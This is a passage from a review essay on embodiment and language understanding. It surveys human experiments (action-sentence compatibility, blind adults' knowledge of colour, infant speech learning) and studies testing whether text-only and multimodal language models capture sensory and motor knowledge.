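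Zwaan and Pecher cite a study in which people saw the pictures 45 minutes after reading the sentences and still recognised the matching ones more accurately. So people in these experiments can't be forming images only because a picture follows every sentence.

### Handing over a pen

The best-known evidence for action's role in understanding language was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. People judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body to press a button. "Art handed you the pen" describes movement towards the reader, and "You handed Art the pen" describes movement away. People responded faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the difference was 155 milliseconds, or roughly 9% of the average response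 time of about 1.8 seconds.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested it again in 18 laboratories. Glenberg, Kaschak and Zwaan all took part, so sceptics did not run the study alone. After exclusions, the sample was 1,278 people, of whom 903 were native speakers of English and the rest spoke it fluently. Each person held down a key while listening to a sentence. If it made sense, they let go and pressed another key, either nearer to the body or farther away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The researchers measured how long people took to let go. These are the averages for native speakers, in milliseconds from the start of the sentence:

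| Sentence | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| "Art handed you the pen" | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| "You handed Art the pen" | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The two matching combinations average 1,935 milliseconds, and so do the two mismatching ones. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any effect below 2.5% as negligible. The 95% confidence intervals ran from about −0.6% to 0.4% for native speakers and from −1.2% to 0.9% for non-native speakers. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

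The laboratories used a version of the task from a later paper, so their results don't rule out an effect with the original 2002 procedure. Morey and colleagues also describe nine experiments by another psychologist, Papesh, eight of which failed to produce the effect. The last two copied the 2002 procedure closely and showed no hint of the effect.

Morey and colleagues advise against rejecting the whole theory, because there is other evidence that language engages the motor system, including brain scans that show motor activity while people process language. That is fair, but the scans can't show that people need this activity to understand language.

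### Before or after understanding

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that when a listener hears "kick", a brain scan could show activity in the areas that control the leg even if those areas contributed nothing to understanding the word. The listener might understand "kick" through an abstract concept, and activity might then spread from that concept to the leg areas. Likewise, Pavlov's dog salivated when it heard a bell, but salivating played no part in recognising the bell.

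The picture experiments have the same weakness. A reader could first understand that the eagle is in the sky, then imagine its spread wings, and so respond faster to the drawing. Even a reliable effect wouldn't show whether the mental image was part of understanding the sentence or came afterwards.

Brain damage and brain stimulation provide a better test. Some people with apraxia, a loss of skilled movement that often follows a stroke, can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name one and explain what it is for. Their concept of a hammer evidently doesn't depend on being able to use one. However, Pulvermüller and colleagues (2005) found that applying magnetic pulses to the parts of the brain that control the arm or the leg affected how fast people recognised words for arm and leg actions, so the motor system can influence how people process words. But the task was only to decide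 whether a string of letters was a real word, and a small change in speed doesn't show that people failed to understand the words.

The linguist Sean Trott reaches a similar conclusion in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. He thinks there is considerable evidence that simulation happens, but less convincing evidence that people need it. He also reports a calculation by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that suggests words like "eagle" and "pen" are unrepresentative. A noun, verb or adjective picked at random, weighted by how often people use it, has a 59% chance of being more abstract than the median word. It is hard to say what a simulation of an abstract word like "chance" or "irrelevant" would contain.

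Barsalou could fairly reply that someone who can no longer use a hammer may still simulate how hammers look, sound and feel. Colour is a harder case for his theory because people perceive it only by sight.

### What people blind from birth know

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds "yellow" but might suppose that yellow was a texture. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman tested claims like this in work published in 1985, partly with a blind girl called Kelli. According to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), Kelli knew at the age of four that physical things have colours and thoughts don't, and that people can detect colour only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

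Blind adults judge orange to be close to red and far from blue. They know that staring is longer and more intense than peeking, and that a flash comes and goes while a glow is steady. In most conversations, their language is no different from that of sighted people. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of the evidence, adds that they may be better than sighted people at understanding sentences with difficult grammar. One possible reason is that the back of the brain, which handles vision in sighted people, responds to language in people blind from birth.

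The differences appear when researchers ask about details. Kim and colleagues gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The sighted people then described their piles, and the researchers calculated how often different people used the same words. The table gives this as a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the feature is easier to put into words. The other columns show correlations between the ways people sorted the animals.

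| Feature | Ease of describing | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group (average) | One sighted person with sighted group (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind and sighted people largely agreed about animals' shape and texture but hardly agreed about their colour. Sighted people sorted the animals into piles by colour, such as white or pink, but blind people's sortings showed no such groups. Even for shape and size, the agreement was mainly about broad classes. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

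### Told, or worked out

Blind people knew least about colour, which sighted people find easiest to describe. They should have known most about it if they had learned these facts simply by remembering what sighted people told them.

This evidence is good but not conclusive, since people may talk less about animals' colours even though they could describe them easily. Kim and colleagues know of no evidence that they do. But the reporting bias that worries critics of text-only learning gives some reason to suspect it, because sighted people seldom need to tell one another that sheep are white.

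The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred what animals look like from the kind of animal they are. Asked whether various animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30% of blind participants said that elephants have fur, 45% said that rhinos do and 50% said that hippos do. More than 95% of sighted participants said that all three have skin. Nobody is likely to have told the blind participants that hippos are furry, but they could have inferred it from knowing that hippos are mammals and that mammals generally have fur. Such reasoning sometimes made them more accurate than sighted people. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, against 20% of sighted ones. Asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the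 giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

Colour is harder to work out in this way because related animals often differ in colour and unrelated ones, such as swans, sheep and polar bears, often share it. But people can still reason about why things have the colours they do. Trott describes a 2021 study in which Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked how likely two randomly chosen things of the same kind were to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people agreed that two bananas or two fire engines probably would be and that two pairs of trousers might well not be, and they gave similar reasons. Some blind participants thought polar bears were black, so as to absorb heat in the cold. The fur is actually white, though the skin underneath is black. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that blind participants could make such inferences even about made-up objects, so they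 can't have been recalling facts they had been told.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. They chose pairs of objects with similar shapes but different purposes, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Both groups expected more colours on objects that benefit from being colourful. A separate group rated how much having many colours would help each object serve its purpose, and these ratings correlated at 0.82 with blind people's answers and 0.84 with sighted people's. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

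But when Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference within each pair, two groups of sighted people agreed with each other much more closely (0.86) than blind people agreed with sighted people (0.51). The researchers suggest that sighted people rely partly on memories of actual books, and some sighted participants mentioned books they owned.

Blind people must have learned some colour facts directly from others. Hauptman and colleagues give the example that school buses are yellow, which nobody could work out from what a school bus is for. The inferences also start from things other people have said, such as that a hippo is a mammal. So language is the main source in both cases, but people extend what they hear by reasoning about kinds and purposes.

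### Touch, hearing and company

These results show that people can understand much of what sighted people say about appearances without having seen anything. They can't show that people would understand it without any senses, since blind people can hear, touch, smell and move. When Landau and Gleitman told Kelli to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds raised their faces. She had connected "look" to touch, the sense she used in place of sight.

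Blind and sighted people tend to differ less where touch can replace sight. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, researchers asked both groups to convey words by silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects too big or distant to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up. To convey a banana, for example, people in both groups might mime peeling one.

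This evidence challenges the strongest reading of Barsalou more than it challenges Harnad. Blind people easily meet Harnad's requirement, because they connect thousands of words to touch and hearing. On the strongest reading of Barsalou, people understand each word by re-running the kind of experience it describes, yet blind people reason sensibly about colour with no experience of it to re-run. A defender of this reading could reply that blind people have a different concept of red, which is probably partly true. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. But if a different concept is good enough for so much reasoning and conversation, seeing colours contributes less to understanding language than one might have supposed.

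Trott warns against treating blind people as comparable to language models. Blind people have other senses, as well as needs, plans and families, and they have talked with people since infancy, often about things that they and the other person could both touch. A blind child who is handed a mug and hears the word "mug" has physical co-presence in the full sense. Studies of blindness hold all of this constant, so they can't show how much of it a learner could do without.

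### A tutor and a recording

One experiment with babies separated being with a partner from only seeing and hearing one. Young babies can tell apart the speech sounds of any language, but between 6 and 12 months they get much worse at distinguishing sounds that their own language doesn't use. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tried to reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds from English-only homes.

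Over four weeks, the babies had 12 sessions of 25 minutes each with native speakers of Mandarin, who read picture books and played with toys. The speakers often looked the babies in the eye and called them by name. A second group had the same sessions in English. The researchers then played each baby one Mandarin consonant over and over, and occasionally switched to another that English speakers find hard to tell from it. A baby who turned towards the change saw a toy play a drum or cymbals. The ten babies who finished the Mandarin sessions and the test scored 65.7%, and the 11 in the English group scored 56.7%. Guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies who had grown up with Mandarin in Taiwan.

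Kuhl and colleagues then gave another 32 babies the same speakers and materials on DVD, half with picture and sound and half with sound alone. Neither group learned anything measurable. The babies with the video could see the speaker, the books and the toys, so perceiving the scene was not enough. Bisk and colleagues make a similar claim, that you can't learn language from a television.

The experiment was small, and it does not show what the live speakers contributed. They may have given the babies useful information, for example by looking at a toy as they named it, or they may simply have held the babies' attention better than a screen. The babies learned to distinguish sounds, not to understand words. Some learning of this kind also happens without a live speaker. Kuhl and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which babies picked up patterns from recordings of small artificial languages.

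Some direct evidence supports the participation claim for human infants, at least for one early step in learning a natural language. It is less clear that the result carries over to machines. A language model learns to produce grammatical English from recorded text before anyone has talked to it, so it doesn't share the infants' difficulty with recordings.

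## How much of the sensory world can be learned from text

All of a text-only model's information about how things look, feel and move comes from what people have written. That may be a lot of information, because people constantly write about what they perceive. They complain that the tea is too hot, compare a sunburnt neighbour to a lobster and warn visitors that the top step is slippery.

People rarely mention what everyone can see, and they know many things they have never had a reason to say. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, imagine someone who has to chisel ice off a windscreen with either a golf club or a ham sandwich. Few people have tried either, but anyone who has handled both knows which to choose. The psychologist James Gibson called the actions a thing makes possible its affordances. They depend on the body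 as well as the thing, so a chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that language models learn affordances mostly because people talk about them. Uses that people rarely discuss are therefore a harder test for these models.

### Drying feet with a pair of glasses

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) built such a test to challenge latent semantic analysis (LSA), a model based on word statistics. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each of thousands of texts, such as encyclopedia articles. It then compresses these counts to give each word a vector of 300 to 400 numbers, and words that occur in similar texts get similar vectors. Its inventors thought that people might learn most word meanings from words alone.

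One of the 18 test stories begins, "After wading barefoot in the lake, Erik needed something to get dry." Depending on the version, he then dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. Participants rated how much sense each version made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The table gives average ratings across all 18 stories from participants who judged sense first. The LSA column shows how similar the object's vector was to that of the story's key word.

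| Erik's object | Type of object | LSA similarity | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | Usual | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| Shirt | Unusual, but works | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Glasses | Unusual, and doesn't work | 0.06 | 1.31 |

Glenberg and Robertson expected LSA to fail, because they had chosen the objects so that it would treat the shirt and the glasses alike. People found the difference obvious, so Glenberg and Robertson argued that they must have used information that LSA lacked. They suggested that a reader thinks of the actual object or a perceptual memory of it, works out what it affords, and checks whether those actions fit together. They also concluded that no model built only from relations among words could, even in principle, capture the meaning of a new situation, a claim that one successful text-only model would refute.

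Jones and colleagues reran the test on three such models in 2022. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives to a word, so a probability of 1 in 8 gives a surprisal of 3 and a probability of 1 in 64 gives 6. Two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, showed no reliable difference between objects like the shirt and objects like the glasses. GPT-3, which is several hundred times larger, gave higher surprisal to the glasses, which is enough to undermine the claim about principle. However, GPT-3 didn't reliably distinguish the shirt from the towel, though people do. Whether the object would work explained 34% of the variation in 123 students' ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal explained 13%.

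Jones and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have fallen short because it had no body, or because it lacked something else, such as the ability to reason deliberately. A later experiment favours the second explanation. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems so that they couldn't have been in the models' training data. For example, to knock in a nail without a hammer, a saucepan is a better choice than a screwdriver, although text often mentions hammers and screwdrivers together. The 100 human participants got about 86% right. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower when it had to name an object straight away, but reached 85% when told to evaluate each object separately before choosing. GPT-3.5 did far worse.

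Most of the people (65%) said they had pictured the objects, and 23% said they had reasoned about the objects' properties. GPT-4o may have reached the same score in a different way. Its success shows that a system can solve such problems without ever having handled physical objects, but not that text would have been enough, because GPT-4o had also trained on images.

These experiments test whether a model can work out what to do with a thing. Other early studies looked for the structure of perception. Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that text-only models recovered some of the structure of perceived colour, and a year later Patel and Pavlick ran their experiments with grids and colour codes. By 2022, researchers had good evidence that text carries some sensory information but had tested only a few kinds of word.

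### Rating 4,442 words

The broadest test so far is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It compared four models with human ratings of about 4,442 words that appear in two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine they were. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experienced each thing through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body.

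The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini, in versions now several generations old. They received almost the same instructions as the human participants. When the researchers asked how much they experienced something by smell, for example, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers therefore asked how much "human beings" experience it, so the models were predicting what people would say.

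People's ratings differ, so Xu, Peng and colleagues compared how closely each model's ratings matched those of individual people with how closely people's ratings matched one another's. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model's ratings matched people's less closely than people's ratings matched one another's.

| Model | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
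|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The researchers had far fewer pairs of people to compare for the senses and actions than for the other features. Having fewer pairs should have made a difference between models and people harder to detect, so it can't explain the fall.

They also compared how models and people arranged words in relation to each other. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, for example, but pasta's overall sensory profile should be closer to that of noodles. On this measure, the OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on non-sensory features, but much worse on actions. The Google models did much worse on both senses and actions than on non-sensory features, with no significant difference between senses and actions. The steady decline from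 non-sensory features to senses to actions is clearer for OpenAI's models than for Google's.

Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on actions, both consistent with their results. People may write less about how they move than about what they see and hear, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the features that people's ratings tied most closely to sight, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. Closeness to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

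This pattern is consistent with pictures having helped, but it doesn't show that they did. GPT-4 was also newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has not published the details of its training. Any other change that helped with difficult features might have produced the same pattern, because GPT-3.5 had the most room to improve on them. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it matched people on none of the 11 senses and actions. Xu, Peng and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as further evidence that models struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result also suggests that GPT-4 might have done as well without pictures. A fair test would train the same model with and without images and keep everything else the same.

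A model could also do badly on these ratings because it can't express what it knows in the way the task requires. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human sensory and motor ratings, then tested it on 1,572 English words. The correlation between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 on the English words, so the model hadn't just memorised numbers for those words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the model's ratings for actions.

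During this training, the model received only numerical ratings from people and didn't see or touch anything itself. It probably had some of the sensory information already, and the training taught it to report this on a scale. When Wu and colleagues put the ratings into a question-and-answer format, the training hardly improved the model's direct ratings of individual words. The format should have mattered less if the training had given the model a better general grasp of the senses. Access to images evidently doesn't guarantee human-like answers about sight, because GPT-4o-mini can take pictures as input, yet its visual ratings before the training had a slightly negative correlation with people's.

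### Looking at the vectors

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty with ratings by examining a model's internal vectors. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mainly studied a version of LLaMA3-70B trained only to predict text. They gave it example descriptions paired with words, then had it supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, it got 89% right. They then compared the vectors the model had formed from the descriptions with people's judgements.

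The match was close. People had rated, for example, animals for speed and size, and clothing for age. The vectors' predictions correlated with these ratings at above 0.5 in 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature, with a median of 0.82. The vectors were less accurate at predicting which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a maximum of about 68% set by the differences between people. The largest gaps involved colour, followed by texture and shape. People blind from birth also differed most from sighted people on colour when they sorted animals.

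The two Xu teams' results conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Models seem to learn a lot from text about how things compare, but less about which sense or part of the body people use to experience them. For example, encyclopedias describe how fast a cheetah is relative to other animals, but people rarely write about how much an advisor involves the torso. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model may not use these vectors when it writes ordinary text.

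Huh and colleagues went further in 2024, proposing that as text and image models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a single reality. If it is true, text might eventually teach a model whatever pictures could.

Their test used 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. Suppose one picture shows a mug. An image model finds the 10 pictures whose vectors are closest to it, while a language model finds the 10 captions closest to the mug's caption. The score for the mug is the share of items on both lists:

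score = (number of items on both lists) ÷ 10

Huh and colleagues reported that better language models agreed more with image models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and got an average score of 0.135 for one pair of models. This means that when each model listed the 10 nearest neighbours of an item, the two lists shared between one and two entries on average. Chance would give a score of about 0.01.

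Koepke and colleagues point out that this is a coarse test. If only a few of the 1,024 pictures show mugs, both models will pick those because nothing else comes close. In a much larger collection, the image model might find mugs photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of mug. When the researchers searched 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. Two image models, or two language models, continued to agree as the collection grew. An image model and a language model also continued to agree if the lists grew in proportion to the collection. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the members of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer showed the steady rise in agreement.

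Other studies are more favourable to the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the shared structure reflects fairly subtle distinctions that match human judgements. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), rotating a language model's space roughly lines it up with a vision model's. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that poor captions were hiding the trend. They tested 21 language models, many of them recent, and correlated each model's score on a broad exam with its agreement with an image model. The correlation was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality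 seems to matter more than length.

With good captions, agreement between text and image models rose above 0.3. That was higher than for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 that Herbst and colleagues found between two models of the same kind. They recovered the trend but didn't answer the objection about scale, because they again used 1,024 pairs at a time. Koepke and colleagues had found that neither better language models nor richer captions produced agreement on fine detail.

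This is good evidence that text can teach a model which kinds of thing are alike, but not that text can replace sight. The language model also relied on a person to look at each picture and describe the important parts, and without those descriptions it would have had nothing to compare.

### Knowing when asked

However much sensory structure text-only training leaves in a model, the Chlapanis and colleagues study mentioned earlier suggests that even the leading models often don't use it when they talk, at least for abstract words. People tie even abstract words to experience. "Art", for example, may bring to mind a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

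The task of listing whatever comes to mind was taken from two earlier experiments with people. The categories in the first included mere verbal association as well as feelings, social matters and sensory or motor experience. The rating task came from a third experiment and used 14 named dimensions, such as colour, sound, movement and emotion. The table gives the average correlations.

| Task | Best model with people | People with people |
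|---|---|---|
| List four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| List five properties for each of 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Models did better at rating than at listing even when the words were the same. On the 93 nouns in both the first list and the rating task, they reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 0.25 and 0.31 on the first list. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. They mentioned sensory and motor properties about as often as people did, but for different words.

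The people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations, which might have lowered the agreement. But the second experiment used another list and gave almost the same result. Training on text can't explain all of the disagreement either. Chlapanis and colleagues could test two models in the versions that existed before their developers turned them into chatbots. These versions scored 0.41 and 0.45, against 0.37 and 0.36 for the finished chatbots, so training them as assistants apparently made their associations less like people's.

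These results don't clearly show a failure to understand. A lawyer who hears "justice" and thinks of courts and statutes understands the word at least as well as someone who thinks of anger. The free-listing task has no wrong answers, and it measures what a speaker mentions first, which depends on habit and on what the speaker thinks the questioner wants. A model that gives good ratings when someone names the dimension must have the relevant information in some form. In two smaller models, the researchers found internal features that tracked most of the dimensions. When they strengthened one of these features, the model listed more properties of the matching kind.

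In ordinary conversation, however, nobody names the property to be judged. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to use to carry hot soup to a neighbour, and it suggests a thin plastic bag. That is a failure even if the chatbot could have rated the bag's heat resistance correctly when asked. If deep understanding means having a mental model of the situation, the relevant facts have to enter that model without anyone asking about them. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that this happens in language models, since it found that their predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

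So when a model doesn't use something it knows, that is a failure of understanding if the knowledge should have changed its answer, and otherwise only a difference in style. By this standard, the unusual-use problems are more informative than the lists of properties. GPT-4o made some mistakes on the unusual-use problems that it avoided when Gjerde and colleagues told it to consider each object in turn. Such failures are real but look fixable without a body, and many newer models already reason step by step before they answer.

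Chlapanis and colleagues also compared two text-only Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to versions of the same sizes that take images. If a lack of images caused the gap between models and people, the versions with vision should have been closer to people, but they weren't. When listing properties, they were slightly further away at the smaller size (by 0.02) and clearly further away at the larger (by 0.10). When rating words, they scored 0.46 against 0.51 for the smaller text-only model, and 0.52 against 0.70 for the larger. These pairs are better matched than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they may also differ in their text data and later training. The researchers therefore call the comparison suggestive, and it doesn't show that images harm a model's grasp of words.

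## Whether training on images and action improves language understanding

The leading models have no matching text-only versions, so the evidence on how training on images affects language ability comes from smaller models that researchers train twice, once with images and once without.

A fair test compares a model trained on text alone with a model of the same design and size trained on text and pictures. Researchers also have to decide whether to give both models the same total amount of training or the same text. If the total is the same, pictures replace some of the second model's text, and it may do worse only because it was trained on less text. If the text is the same, the second model trains for longer, and it may do better because of the extra training.

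Captions also complicate the comparison because they are text. A model trained on captioned photographs gets millions of phrases like "a mug on a wooden table" that are missing from the matched text-only model's training data. Training a third model on the captions alone would control for this, but most of the studies below don't include one. The Qwen3 pairs that Chlapanis and colleagues compared may have differed in several of these ways at once.

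### Pictures on top of the same text

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, kept the text the same and added pictures. The researchers, from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text. They added 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens, which came from captioned images and from web documents that mix images with text. They then gave the models 16 tests that contain no pictures. These are some of the scores for the largest model, in per cent:

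| Test | Text only | 25 billion added | 50 billion added | 75 billion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 16 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 78.4 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 77.8 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 62.0 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 60.6 |
| Spatial reasoning (SpatialEval) | 36.0 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 41.4 |

The second row is the most surprising, because the PIQA score hardly changed. PIQA tests physical knowledge, and its lead author, Yonatan Bisk, predicted that text would leave gaps in what a model knows about the physical world. If pictures filled those gaps, the score should have gone up. WinoGrande, which is made of puzzles like the one about the car and the parking space, shows no benefit either.

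Spatial reasoning did improve, though the size of the gain is uncertain because scores fluctuated during training. The text-only model scored 40.3 after 225 billion tokens but fell to 36.0 by the end. Averaged over the last three saved versions of each model, the score was 38.1 without multimodal data and 42.2 with the most, a gain of about four points. Among the smaller models, the gain was nine points at one size and less than half a point at the next size up. Wu and colleagues report a steadier pattern on the maze and map parts of the test, where the advantage grew with model size.

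Pictures plausibly teach a model something about space that helps it process text, but part of the gain may come from extra text in the training data. The model with the most multimodal data was trained on 30% more tokens than its counterpart, and some of those tokens were text. No version was trained on the same documents with the images removed.

Wu and colleagues also estimated what the pictures cost. They fitted curves showing how well a model predicts text for a given amount of computing, then read off how much more computing the mixed models would need to match a text-only one. The answers were 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% for the three mixtures. For the richest mixture, which has three multimodal tokens for every ten of text, the model needs only 0.899 times as much computing on text, but the multimodal tokens multiply the total by 1.3:

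1.3 × 0.899 ≈ 1.169

The multimodal data helped the model predict ordinary text, enough to replace about a tenth of the computing it would have spent training on text. But processing that data took about 2.7 times as much computing as it saved. A developer who cared only about predicting text would do better to train on more text, as long as more was available.

### Video, captions and blank pictures

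In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), a team from Meta and New York University that included LeCun, tested whether a model can learn from video without getting worse at language, partly because good text is running out. They trained some models on 520 billion tokens of text alone and others on the same amount of text plus about as many multimodal tokens. They then measured each model's perplexity on text it hadn't seen. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

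On web text, the model trained on text and on video with no accompanying words did slightly better than the text-only model. The model trained on text and captioned images did worst, and the model trained on a mixture of video, captioned images and records of movement did slightly worse than the text-only model. On a second collection of writing, less like the training text, every multimodal model did slightly worse than the text-only one.

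Tong and colleagues suspect that captions make a model worse at predicting text because their wording differs from that of other prose. They compared three sets of captions with ordinary web text, and the sets that differed more from it raised perplexity more. This is good news for developers who want models that can see. But hundreds of billions of tokens of video barely changed how well the model predicted text, which is less encouraging for anyone who expected video to teach a model what writers leave out.

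*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, suggests that training on text helps a model with images more than training on images helps it with language. The researchers kept the amount of visual training the same and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. The models got better at every kind of question about images and at generating images, even without a text prompt. When the researchers instead kept the amount of text the same and added captioned images for the models to describe, language scores fell slightly. Training the models to generate images made no clear difference to their language.

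The researchers then varied what the images showed. They trained each model on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, and compared its perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone.

| Images | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| A single flat colour | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Training on images of flat colours improved the model's text prediction, while training on real-world photographs made it slightly worse. A plain blue rectangle contains no information about objects such as mugs, so the improvement can't have come from knowing more about the world. The researchers think that learning two tasks together has a general benefit, but that hard tasks also compete for the model's limited capacity. Whatever the explanation, a small gain in text prediction after adding images is poor evidence that the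 images gave the words meaning.

Video slightly improved perplexity on web text in Meta's March study and slightly worsened it in Meta's August study. The two studies used different videos and amounts of training, and the August study used a single random starting point for each model. Both effects are small, so video probably has little effect on text prediction at this scale.

The August researchers also tested how far a connection between a word and a sight carries over from one task to another. They used computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and removed a concept, such as yellow, from one part of the training. A model that had learned about yellow only by describing scenes and answering questions about them couldn't draw yellow objects any better than a model that had never been trained on the word. The reverse was also true. Relations such as "behind" and "to the right" partly carried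 over from answering questions to drawing. People seem to use a single concept of yellow across tasks, since a person who can recognise yellow can also pick out a yellow crayon, but these models had learned largely separate skills. Models that had drawn yellow objects did, however, later learn to answer questions about them faster than models that had not.

### When words are scarce

Large models are trained on far more words than any child hears, so images may add little to their understanding of language. Images might help more when a learner has been exposed to few words.

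Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used recordings from a camera that one small child wore on his head. They trained a model to match the video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Brenden Lake, who argued the "yes" side in New York, was one of the researchers. The model learned to connect some common nouns with the right pictures, including pictures of objects that didn't appear in the recordings. This shows that a learner can connect some words to sights just by tracking what occurs together in a fraction of one child's experience. It doesn't show whether those connections help with the rest of language, such as grammar or following a story.

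The BabyLM Challenge tests this more directly. Its entrants train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up. In 2024 and 2025 it had a track for models that also learned from images. No 2024 entry in that track beat the organisers' own models. The organisers have since dropped the track, according to *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026).

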